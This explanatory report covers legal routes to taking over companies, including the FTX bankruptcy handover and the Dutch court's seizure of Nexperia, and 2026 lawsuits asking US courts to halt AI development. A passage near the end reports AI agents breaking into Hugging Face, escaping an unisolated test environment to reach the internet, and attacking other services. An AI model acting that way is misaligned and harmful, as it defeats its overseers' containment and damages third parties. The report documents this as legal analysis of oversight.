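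Critics accuse Sullivan & Cromwell of pressuring or deceiving Bankman-Fried into signing. *FTX'd*, by the law professors Lipson and Skeel, presents evidence of what it calls "apparent errors, omissions, and deceptions" in the firm's work for him and the company. Cleary read emails between the firm and Bankman-Fried and found no improper pressure. He also stressed that Bankman-Fried had his own experienced lawyers, who helped draft the document. Lipson and Skeel reply that Cleary addressed little of their evidence. They interviewed Bankman-Fried and his parents, who have an obvious interest in the answer, but Sullivan & Cromwell declined to speak to them. Although Bankman-Fried was certainly under pressure that night, no judge was pressing him to sign.

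Creditors of a bankrupt company get paid before its shareholders do, so when a company owes far more than it owns, its shares, and the control that comes with them, are worth close to nothing. FTX could not repay its customers, and nobody would rescue it. On November 8, Binance signed a non-binding agreement to buy the exchange, but it backed out the next day.

Refusing would not have kept Bankman-Fried in charge for long either. A foreign regulator had already moved against one of his companies, his senior lawyers were leaving, and creditors in many countries could soon have started seizing whatever assets they found. Filing for bankruptcy at least prevented those seizures and let him choose who would take over. For the founder of a thriving company, by contrast, control is worth billions of dollars, and he can afford years of litigation to keep it.

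Bankman-Fried seems to have regretted his decision within days. He told a reporter that his next step was to "win a jurisdictional battle vs. Delaware". But Ray now held the corporate powers, and he told employees and the public that Bankman-Fried did not speak for the company.

### What Ray had to find

The signature gave Ray authority over everything the bankrupt companies owned, but he still had to find it. FTX had no accurate list of its bank accounts or of the people who could sign for them. Ray's team contacted every bank that might hold FTX's cash, asked it to freeze withdrawals, and warned it not to take instructions from Bankman-Fried or the other old signatories. By November 17 they had traced about $564 million across the group. Only $170 million of that belonged to companies in the bankruptcy, and more than half was held by LedgerX, a regulated and apparently solvent subsidiary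 that Ray had left out of the filing.

Digital coins were much harder to secure. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a secret number, can transfer the coins in it, and no bank can refuse or reverse the transfer. Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang had controlled access to the main businesses' coins. FTX had used an unsecured group email account as the master login for some of its most sensitive keys. Replacing the chief executive did not change the keys, so Ray's team had to create new wallets, with keys kept offline, and move the coins into them before anyone else could move them.

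Ray's team was too slow to save all of the coins. On the day of the bankruptcy filing, someone began unauthorized transfers that took at least $372 million, by Ray's early count. His team had secured about $740 million by November 17, so the thieves got roughly a third of the combined total. After the filing, someone also created about $300 million worth of new FTT without permission. Ray complained that the founders had failed to identify other wallets that might belong to the company.

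Daniel Friedberg, a former senior lawyer at FTX, later alleged that the new team had left withdrawals open at the US exchange for several days. Dorsey refused to consider his statement, calling it full of hearsay and speculation. Whether or not Friedberg was right, the first hours of a handover are dangerous because a public bankruptcy filing alerts everyone who still has a password before the new managers have found out which passwords exist.

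A receiver who took over an AI developer would have the same problem with model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Their theft would be harder to detect than the theft of a coin, which disappears from the owner's wallet and leaves a public record of where it went next. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so the new managers might never find out.

Ray's team also had trouble getting into FTX's data. Outsiders had been trying to break into the data stores, and advisers warned Ray that opening them carelessly might expose the contents to theft. Until he could get in safely, he could not list the company's 50 largest creditors. Paper records were little help because FTX had no accounting department, supervisors had approved payments by replying to chat messages with emojis, and Bankman-Fried had encouraged employees to use apps that deleted their messages.

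Ray could not get a complete list of FTX's employees. Some people who appeared to work there did not respond to repeated attempts to reach them. But a core group stayed and helped him, and he wrote that they had been critical to the company. He believed many employees had known nothing about the missing deposits and had lost their own savings. Those employees had good reason to cooperate with anyone who might recover the money. Employees who still believed in their founder and still held valuable shares might have been much less helpful.

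Within six days, Ray had restructuring advisers, lawyers, private investigators, specialists in tracing cryptocurrency and a cybersecurity firm working for him. He also appointed five independent directors, one of them a former chief judge of the federal district court in Delaware. A court taking over a technology company would need a similar team ready on the first day.

### The contest with the Bahamas

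Bankman-Fried ran FTX from the Bahamas, where a subsidiary, FTX Digital Markets, employed some of its executives and staff. The Bahamian authorities had acted against that subsidiary on November 10, hours before he signed. Its provisional liquidator, Brian Simms, was to protect its property while a Bahamian court decided whether to close it down. Ray left the subsidiary out of his petitions, and he and Simms then both claimed authority over parts of the same business.

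Simms asked a bankruptcy court in New York to recognize his appointment under Chapter 15, the part of US bankruptcy law for foreign insolvencies. Ray's lawyers asked to move that case to Delaware, arguing that it "simply makes no sense" for two courts to handle related companies, ION Analytics reported. They also accused the Bahamian government of directing unauthorized access to FTX's systems after the bankruptcy filing. On November 17 the Bahamian securities commission announced that on November 12 it had ordered the subsidiary's digital assets transferred to the commission's own wallet to protect them. Ray's team and at least one thief were also moving FTX's coins that first weekend.

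A bankruptcy filing in the United States triggers an automatic stay, which forbids creditors to sue the company, collect from it or seize its property. The stay takes effect on filing, without a hearing. Cleary considered it a sound reason for FTX to file in the United States, because it applies worldwide and Bahamian law offers less protection. In practice, though, a US judge can punish only people who are within reach of US courts or have property in the country. A foreign government acting on its own territory has little to fear from a contempt order. In January 2023 Ray and the Bahamian liquidators agreed to cooperate.

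The stay also has an exception for governments. Section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a "governmental unit" continue to enforce its police and regulatory powers, but not collect a money judgment. Filing for Chapter 11 would therefore not stop a regulator from seeking or enforcing a safety injunction against an AI developer, though it could let the developer delay paying a fine. Congress defined governmental units to include foreign states, so the Bahamian commission had at least an argument that the exception covered its actions.

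### If Bankman-Fried had refused

Bankman-Fried could have put FTX into Chapter 11 and stayed in charge at first, because FTX would have been a debtor in possession, as it was under Ray. *A New Deal for Corporate Bankruptcy* (Lubben, 2025) explains that Congress made this arrangement the default for companies of every size in 1978. Before that, a separate chapter, used mainly for companies with publicly traded shares, required an independent trustee.

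To remove Bankman-Fried, a creditor, another interested party or the U.S. Trustee would have had to ask the judge for a trustee under section 1104. The U.S. Trustee is a Justice Department official who monitors bankruptcy cases but does not run companies. The judge must order the appointment of a trustee for "cause", which includes fraud, dishonesty, incompetence and gross mismanagement by current management. The judge must also order it if a trustee would serve the interests of creditors, shareholders and the estate (the property in the bankruptcy). The U.S. Trustee then normally selects someone independent, whom the judge must approve.

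The federal appeals court for Delaware, the Third Circuit, requires clear and convincing evidence for such an appointment. The facts Ray reported on November 17 would probably have met that standard, but on November 11 most of that evidence was inside a company that Bankman-Fried controlled. Creditors would have had to give him notice and wait for a hearing, and he would have held the wallet keys in the meantime.

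If Bankman-Fried had refused to file for bankruptcy, creditors could have filed an involuntary petition under section 303. When a company has at least 12 eligible creditors, at least three must join the petition, and their claims must not be in genuine dispute. In 2022 their unsecured claims had to total at least $18,600, which has since risen to $21,050. Customers who could not withdraw their deposits could easily have met this amount.

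The company then has 21 days to respond. Unless it consents, the creditors must usually prove that it is generally not paying its debts as they come due. Until the judge rules, the company can carry on its business and sell property as if nobody had filed, unless the court orders otherwise. Creditors who fear that the property will vanish can ask for a trustee immediately, but they still need a hearing. Even a few days' delay would have given an owner willing to hide digital coins time to do so.

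### Why a solvent company is hard to reach

A company that pays its bills can usually defeat an involuntary petition, even if it is unprofitable. An AI developer can lose billions of dollars a year and still pay every supplier, as long as investors keep providing cash. If it refuses to pay a debt it disputes in good faith, that creditor's claim does not count toward the petition. It could also pay small creditors who threatened to file.

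Creditors who file without good grounds also take a risk. If the judge dismisses the petition, they may have to pay the company's legal costs, and if they filed in bad faith, they may also owe damages, including punitive damages. For a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a few days of wrongful bankruptcy could cost more than most creditors could pay. People who wanted to use bankruptcy to stop a dangerous project would have trouble showing they filed mainly to get paid.

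Even when a company files for Chapter 11 voluntarily, a court can dismiss the case if the company is not in financial distress. In January 2023 the Third Circuit ordered the dismissal of a bankruptcy that Johnson & Johnson had arranged for a subsidiary facing lawsuits over talcum powder. The subsidiary was not in distress because its parent had promised to fund its liabilities.

An AI developer could still become insolvent if investors lost confidence or it lost a very large lawsuit. A trustee might then take over, but the trustee's main duty would be to get as much value as possible for creditors. If the company's best model were its most valuable asset, the trustee would have a financial reason to keep selling access to it or to sell the weights to another developer. Only a regulator or a court with a separate legal ground could require the model to stay switched off.

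### An investigator instead of a trustee

Because Ray had replaced the old managers, no one needed a trustee to remove them. The U.S. Trustee still asked Dorsey early in the case to order the appointment of an examiner, an outsider who investigates a bankrupt company's affairs and reports to the court but normally does not run the business. Lipson explained in an interview with Temple Law that Dorsey refused because the insiders had already given up control to Ray.

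The Third Circuit reversed him on January 19, 2024. Under section 1104(c), if an eligible party requests an examiner, the court "shall" order the appointment when the company's fixed, unsecured debts exceed $5 million, excluding certain kinds such as trade debts and taxes. FTX owed customers billions. The statute also calls for an investigation "as is appropriate", and FTX's lawyers argued that those words gave the judge a choice. Restrepo (2024), in *In re FTX Trading*, held that they apply to the investigation, not to the appointment. A judge must therefore order the appointment but keeps "broad discretion" over the investigation's scope, length and cost, as ABI's *Third Circuit Says Bankruptcy Courts Have No Discretion to Deny Examiner Motions* noted.

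Restrepo thought an independent investigation was especially important because of the doubts about Sullivan & Cromwell. A company that replaces its own management also chooses its own lawyers, subject to the judge's approval, and FTX kept Sullivan & Cromwell, which had worked for it on 20 matters since July 2021. FTX had paid the firm about $8.6 million for that work. Dorsey approved the choice in January 2023, partly because FTX had hired a second firm to handle matters where Sullivan & Cromwell had a conflict. A trustee might well have chosen different lawyers, but they would have needed time to learn the business while coins were disappearing.

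Cleary became examiner in early 2024 and had 60 days to write his report. He made it public on May 23, a year and a half after the bankruptcy began. He found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell had known about the fraud, and he agreed with Dorsey's decision to approve the firm. But he thought the firm should have handed over one investigation, into the purchase of LedgerX, on which it had advised FTX. He asked to look further into the LedgerX purchase and into the firm's work on Bankman-Fried's purchase of shares in the trading platform Robinhood. In September he concluded in a second report that the Robinhood work had created no conflict, according to the ABA Journal's *Report finds no conflicts by Sullivan & Cromwell*.

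Lipson and Skeel blame the law firm's resistance to having any examiner for the narrow scope and short deadline of Cleary's investigation. This complaint is easier to accept than their stronger claims about deception. The legal question was simple, but the dispute over it lasted about a year, and the people under scrutiny stayed in their roles throughout. An examiner can establish afterwards whether a handover was honest, but would be little help to a court trying to stop something within weeks.

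### The Anthropic shares

The assets Ray found included a stake in Anthropic, an AI developer. FTX had invested $500 million in the company in 2021 and held about 7.8 percent of it in early 2024. By then, demand for large language models had raised the value of the shares considerably. ABI reported that Dorsey approved a sale in February 2024 after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected.

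In March FTX agreed to sell 29.5 million shares, two-thirds of its stake in Anthropic, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The price was about $30 a share, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid. At that price the remaining third was worth about $440 million. ATIC Third International Investment was the largest buyer, at about $500 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* linked it to Mubadala, an investment fund tied to the government of Abu Dhabi. The trading firm Jane Street bought about $100 million of the shares, and funds managed by Fidelity bought more than $44 million.

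Dorsey had to decide whether the sale was good for FTX's creditors. A national security agency might have asked instead whether a foreign government should own part of a leading AI developer. The shares reportedly carried no votes, and a 7.8 percent stake would not have controlled Anthropic even with votes. The bankruptcy gave Ray and Dorsey power over who received the shares and at what price, but no say in which models Anthropic trained.

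## Nexperia: a Dutch court suspends a chipmaker's chief executive

On October 1, 2025, a court in Amsterdam suspended Zhang Xuezheng, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nexperia, within hours of a request from his own colleagues and without hearing his side. Unlike FTX's founder, who signed his company over to John Ray, Zhang did not sign over control. By October 7 the court had also put nearly all of the owner's shares under an administrator. New managers took charge of the Dutch head office, but the company's Chinese subsidiary stopped following their instructions. The court was still issuing orders against the Chinese owner in November 2026.

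### What the Enterprise Chamber can do

The Enterprise Chamber is a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that specializes in company disputes. Its main procedure is the inquiry, in which it appoints investigators to examine how a company has been managed. Shareholders with a large enough stake, trade unions with members at the company, and an advocate general acting in the public interest can all petition for an inquiry. The company can also petition for an inquiry into itself, so its directors can use the procedure against a colleague.

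The petitioner must show well-founded reasons to doubt that the company's policy and conduct are sound. It does not have to prove mismanagement, because the investigators look into that later. If their report supports a finding of mismanagement, the Chamber can dismiss directors permanently or annul the company's decisions.

Since an inquiry often takes more than six months, the Chamber can impose "immediate measures" in the meantime. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, it does so when the company, its business or the investigation needs them. It can suspend a director, appoint another or transfer shares to an administrator before any investigation has taken place. Such measures are common. *Uitstotingsverzoek bij onoplosbare impasse joint venture-vennootschap* (Schreurs, 2025) discusses an August 2025 case in which the Chamber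 appointed a new director with a casting vote to a deadlocked joint venture.

A Dutch petitioner can start from doubts about how a company is run, which are easier to establish in a day than the likely irreparable harm an American plaintiff must show. But the Chamber's task is to protect the company, so someone who feared that a well-managed company was making a dangerous product would have to explain why stopping the product would serve the company's interests.

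### The case against Zhang

Zhang founded Wingtech, a Shanghai-listed company that holds Nexperia through a Hong Kong company, Yuching Holding. Wingtech paid more than 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) for Nexperia between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers buy in enormous numbers.

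Western governments distrusted this ownership. According to *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025), Nexperia's managers asked the Dutch economics ministry in late 2023 for help in gaining recognition as a Dutch company. Zhang resisted the changes this required. The United States put Wingtech on an export blacklist in 2024 and extended the restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, so Nexperia could lose access to American technology.

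In *Nexperia*, the Dutch lawyer Hennis (2025) explains the Chamber's two reasons for doubting Zhang's management. He had told Nexperia to order €200 million of products from a Chinese company he controlled. Nexperia did not need the products and could not use them, and the Chamber thought he was trying to cover the other company's losses. He had also failed to honor a commitment to the Dutch state to set up a supervisory board with real powers. Shortly before the petition, he had moved against a fellow director and several senior managers.

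All of this was provisional. The Chamber returned to the case in February 2026 and used milder language, finding that a conflict of interest "has been handled without due care".

### The minister's order and the court's measures

On September 30, 2025, before the court acted, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. Karremans explained in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), a letter to parliament of October 14, that he believed Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company he owned. The order let the minister block harmful decisions for up to a year but left everyone at Nexperia in their jobs.

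The next day Nexperia petitioned the Enterprise Chamber. In a statement quoted by All About Industries, Wingtech said the executives behind the petition were chief legal officer Ruben Lichtenberg, chief financial officer Stefan Tilger and chief operating officer Achim Kempe. They had considered going to court before the minister acted, according to the law firm CMS.

The Chamber suspended Zhang the same day, October 1. Sources disagree about what else it did then. Hennis and CMS write that it granted all the measures at once, including the transfer of the shares. The law firm Loyens & Loeff links the new director and the share transfer to rulings of October 7, 8 and 13. The Chamber confirmed Zhang's suspension on October 7 after an emergency hearing, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The other measures were in place by mid-October.

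| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To protect Europe's supply of chips | To protect Nexperia and its business |
| Who started it | The minister | Nexperia, represented by some of its directors |
| What it controlled | The minister could block decisions that threatened production, knowledge or the company's survival. | The Chamber suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a decisive vote, and put all shares but one under an administrator. |
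| What became of it | The minister suspended it on November 19, 2025. | The Chamber upheld the measures in February 2026 and added others in November. |

The share transfer mattered because shareholders choose a company's directors. If Yuching had kept its votes, it could have tried to replace the executives who petitioned against Zhang. Yuching remains the legal owner, and the Chamber left it one share so it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

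Karremans insisted that the two procedures were legally separate, but the state joined the court case to explain its order. Nexperia's works council, which represents the employees, joined too. In December 2025 the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed that the state had also supported the directors' requests. The ministry wrote that it had no opinion on what was best for Nexperia, but that suspending Zhang would reduce the threat that had prompted the order.

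### Acting without hearing the other side

Hennis writes that the Chamber had never before granted immediate measures without hearing the other side. He thinks the decision may conflict with the right to a fair hearing, especially since it affected a shareholder's property.

The Chamber justified its haste in a later ruling, saying that the American restrictions and the minister's order had put Nexperia's operations in immediate danger and that the company could have lost vital knowledge. The judges wanted to "freeze" the situation for a few days until both sides could argue the case. In February 2026 the Chamber stated that the minister's order played no role in its decision to keep the measures in place. The two positions are compatible, because by then the judges were asking how Nexperia's managers and owner had behaved.

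This procedure took less time than the 106 days the US government needed to put a receiver in charge of Chinese-owned Jupiter Systems, partly because the petitioners already worked at Nexperia, knew about the disputed orders and could run the company once Zhang was gone. By February 2026, Tilger was interim chief executive, Kempe and Lichtenberg still worked alongside him, and Guido Dierick was the court-appointed director, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026).

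Their promotion also gives Wingtech a reason to question their motives. Hours after executives file to remove their boss, a judge who has heard only from them cannot easily tell whether they are trying to protect the company or take it over. In this case, Wingtech could at least respond within days.

The Chamber at first ordered everyone to keep the case secret so that Nexperia, Zhang and the minister could look for a solution. Wingtech published the outcome on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and the Chamber lifted the secrecy order on October 13.

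### The part of the company the court could not reach

China responded on October 4, three days after the suspension, by requiring a license for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese sites to customers. Nexperia's factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, which plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut into chips, package and test. Before the dispute, most of the wafers went to China, which made Nexperia especially vulnerable to the license requirement.

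Carmakers soon ran short of chips. Honda stopped making some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. On November 1 the United States and China announced an arrangement to let exports resume.

Karremans suspended his order on November 19, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs told parliament that China was now granting export licenses and that suspending the order would help the talks with Beijing. Nexperia now only had to keep the minister informed when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. Karremans could risk this partly because the court's measures still kept Zhang out. China's pressure had worked on Karremans, who could bargain with his own order but had no power to offer Beijing an end to the court's measures.

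Some members of parliament thought the minister had handled the intervention badly. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, a speaker for the Volt party accepted that he had needed to intervene but called the execution messy. The speaker asked whether he had foreseen China's reaction and whether his order would have been enough without the court.

Meanwhile Nexperia's head office and its Chinese unit had split. The head office complained that the unit ignored its instructions, and the unit complained that the head office had cut off its wafers. Just Auto reported that the Dutch side had stopped the shipments because of non-payment. According to Automotive Logistics, some carmakers bought wafers from Nexperia in Europe and sent them to the Chinese unit themselves.

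Nexperia's factories in Germany, Britain, Malaysia and the Philippines stayed with the head office, but in China the local managers sided with the owner, and the Chinese authorities backed the managers and the owner. Distance does not explain the split, since all of these factories are outside the Netherlands. Nexperia's new leaders still had formal control of the Chinese subsidiaries because Nexperia owned them, but to use it they needed the local managers to obey or Chinese officials to force them to. A court trying to take over an AI developer with data centers abroad could face the same difficulty, even if every executive at headquarters cooperated.

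The Chinese unit also found ways to manage without Europe. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reported that the unit was producing 12-inch wafers. The Dutch side can gain less by withholding its own wafers as the split continues.

### Wingtech's defense and the February ruling

Zhang did not attend the Chamber's public hearing on January 14, 2026. His lawyers and Wingtech's described him as a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through a difficult political situation, and claimed that the minister's intervention had surprised Wingtech. Just Auto had expected Wingtech to argue that Zhang's strategy suited a subsidiary of a Chinese group with major customers in China.

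This is a reasonable defense of the strategy, since a court should be slow to replace a chief executive for favoring the company's largest market. But it did not explain why he had withheld information from other executives. At the hearing, Zhang's own lawyer disclosed that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories to lower the risk of American sanctions. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that other executives had not been told about the plan, called "Project Rainbow".

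Nexperia's lawyers accused Wingtech of following a "scorched earth" strategy since October, according to NL Times' *Dutch chipmaker Nexperia alleges Chinese parent company damaged value to retake control*.

On February 11, 133 days after the petition, the Chamber ordered an inquiry and kept all its measures in place. It found indications that Zhang had changed the strategy without consulting colleagues, stopped following agreements with the ministry, restricted the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal. It acknowledged that the split had developed after its own intervention. It thought the company now needed calm and managers who were free of the conflict with the shareholder.

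That reasoning is hard on Wingtech, because the measures helped set off the conflict that then became a reason to prolong them. But the alternative was to return Nexperia to an owner whose conduct the judges had just decided to investigate, while the American rules that had alarmed Nexperia's managers could still come back.

Wingtech said it was "profoundly disappointed and strongly dissatisfied", and a spokesman for China's foreign ministry blamed improper interference by the Dutch government, according to China Daily. But Wingtech welcomed the fact that the inquiry would also cover the interim managers, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported. Yuching separately asked a court in Arnhem for permission to question senior Nexperia executives as witnesses. Nexperia opposed the request at a hearing in May (Nexperia, 2026).

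Wingtech has also taken the dispute to the Dutch Supreme Court and challenged the minister's order in a separate case. Neither case appears to have been decided by mid-November 2026.

### Rival courts in 2026

In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in Dongguan, a southern Chinese city where Nexperia has a large factory. It demanded 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and asked the court to put it back in charge of the company. Three months later, Wingtech disclosed that the judges there had frozen assets worth 2.1 billion yuan ($315 million) that belonged to Nexperia and a related equipment business, along with the two companies' stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. The freeze covered the shares through which Nexperia's Dutch head office owned its Chinese operations.

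More than a year after Zhang's suspension, the head office still could not see the subsidiaries' financial records. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reported in October that Nexperia had given Wingtech extensive information for its annual accounts and received nothing useful in return.

Nexperia then brought its own suit in Amsterdam, seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, including Zhang. It accuses them of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech dismissed the allegations as one-sided and told investors on November 4 that it had not yet received a summons (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

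The same day, Wingtech disclosed a proposal that it attributed to the court's appointees. Under this "Two Circles" plan, Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. Wingtech called the plan expropriation. The appointees deny that they are trying to expropriate anyone or divide the company. They argue that Wingtech and the local managers have already separated the Chinese business, and that returning control to Wingtech would expose Nexperia to export controls in several countries.

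The Chamber sided with the appointees on November 11. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes the ruling, partly from Wingtech's filings. The judges found that Wingtech's actions were meant to weaken the appointees and amounted to an "abuse of law". They gave Wingtech seven days to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, one for an end to the Dutch inquiry and the other for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the inquiry continued. Wingtech also had to let the appointees approach investors, and it could not talk to those investors itself without written permission.

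Most of these obligations carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million in total. A company that ignored one daily obligation would reach the €100 million limit after 20 days. The overall maximum is about 7 percent of what Wingtech paid for Nexperia, so Wingtech might decide that defiance is worth the fines if it expects to win the company back. But the maximum is also slightly more than Wingtech's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Yicai Global reported had fallen 93 percent to 2.1 billion yuan. Nexperia itself is probably Wingtech's most valuable property within reach of Dutch courts.

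Wingtech intends to appeal. It argues that the Chamber is interfering in Chinese litigation and that, under Chinese law, the ruling has no effect in China.

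## Lawsuits that ask courts to halt AI development

In the autumn of 2026, plaintiffs in the United States asked judges to stop AI developers from building new models, or to let them do so only under conditions, because the models might be dangerous. Florida made such a request on September 28, eight other states sued in October, and four nonprofit groups followed on November 12. California sued OpenAI days later over the way it tests its models. None of these plaintiffs appears to have won an order by mid-November.

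### Florida's suit and its detour through federal court

James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1 in the state circuit court for Highlands County. He accused them of marketing ChatGPT as safe although it had encouraged users to harm themselves or others, made teenagers dependent on it and collected young children's data. His ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance.

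Uthmeier's complaint was mostly about what a chatbot told people in Florida. He asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, and permanent orders about children's data and OpenAI's safety claims. He did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from training models.

OpenAI moved the case to a federal court, a step called removal. A defendant can remove a case by filing a notice, without a judge's permission, and the state court must then stop work on it unless a federal judge sends it back. Uthmeier had tried to prevent removal by stating in the complaint that he was suing only under Florida law, and that he cited the federal children's privacy law only to show what Florida should treat as unfair.

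Florida's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments for federal jurisdiction "frivolous" and "preposterous" and said they were an attempt at delay, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (July 2026). A federal judge in Fort Pierce sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (September 14, 2026).

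Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dispute over which court should hear the case took up most of the summer. A plaintiff can still seek emergency relief after removal, because the federal judge can grant a TRO while deciding where the case belongs. A defendant with no reasonable grounds for removal may have to pay the other side's legal fees. But an AI developer can easily afford a few weeks of legal fees, so removal is a cheap way to slow down a state court.

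### The September 28 motion

Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which is what Florida calls a preliminary injunction, 119 days after he sued. Stan (2026), in *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models*, listed the orders he wanted. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards
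- stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy
- stop the chatbot from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged

The ban on development would bind Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

Reports of the motion differ on how far that ban would reach. Stan and Law360 describe a ban on developing models. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*, relaying Bloomberg Law, describes a third-party safety review before OpenAI launches a new model. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) describes a ban on releasing new models in Florida that would leave existing models available there.

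The difference matters because a ban on releasing models in Florida would not have prevented some of the worst incidents Uthmeier cited, which took place before any release. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On August 4 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on behalf of several states. According to the letter, OpenAI had tested an agent without the filters it normally uses to block high-risk hacking, and had not confirmed that the test environment was isolated. The agent escaped through a software flaw and reached the internet.

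Uthmeier also cited an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian health-statistics portal. He argued that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*).

This gives OpenAI a procedural objection, because an injunction before trial is supposed to protect what the plaintiff could win at trial, and the June complaint contains no request to halt development and nothing about the July attack. In *Winter*, Roberts thought it important that even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would not have justified a similar permanent order. Uthmeier can reply that he asked in June for an injunction to end the nuisance and prevent future harm. He could also amend the complaint, which would be safer.

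The motion was still pending on November 12, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Uthmeier had been waiting 45 days by then, and there is no sign of a hearing or ruling since.

### The other suits

| Plaintiffs | Filed in 2026 | Court | Main legal theories | Order sought on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
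| Florida | June 1 (motion on September 28) | Circuit court, Highlands County | Deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective product, public nuisance | OpenAI may not develop new models without safeguards approved by a third party. |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | October 14 | State courts, in separate suits | Consumer protection | OpenAI may not develop self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. |
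| Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI | November 12 | San Francisco | Unfair business practices, public nuisance | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division may not develop their most advanced models further. |
| California | By November 17 | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair business practices, public nuisance | OpenAI must end practices that break the state's unfair-competition law. |

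The eight states sued mainly over ChatGPT's effect on its users. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that they accuse OpenAI of making the chatbot overly agreeable and hiding known risks. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the states in its headline calling OpenAI's conduct "willful, dangerous, reckless, and unlawful". The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. According to Xinhua, only some of their demands would restrict self-improving models, so the order in the table is a small part of these cases.

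The nonprofits make by far the broadest request, asking a court to bar five companies from further developing products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) says the aim is to stop systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

California's attorney general accused OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). His case rests on particular incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, which he says lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian trade site's summary of a MediaPost article. He argues that OpenAI puts growth ahead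 of safety and tests powerful models without enough protection. He wants money and an injunction against the allegedly unlawful practices, and the summary mentions no request for a general halt.

California already had an agreement with OpenAI about safety. In October 2025 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose a restructuring that gave OpenAI's investors a more conventional stake in the business. In return, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that requires directors to put the company's mission first when they decide safety questions. The memorandum gives the power to stop a model's release to a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, not to the attorney general. That power would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents were still in testing.

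### Public nuisance and unfair competition

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water, open roads or public health. English courts first used the idea against people who blocked highways or fouled rivers. In his complaint, Uthmeier defines it as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health. A government that proves a public nuisance can ask for an abatement order, which requires those responsible to end it.

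Because the definition is loose, governments have turned to nuisance law when no statute covered a new problem, with mixed results. California cities and counties used it against former makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state was stretching nuisance law to cover the sale of a lawful product.

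One of Florida's own precedents, *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), should worry Uthmeier. An appeals court rejected Miami-Dade County's nuisance suit against gun makers because the makers no longer controlled the guns when someone misused them, and because it thought the county was trying to regulate firearms through the courts.

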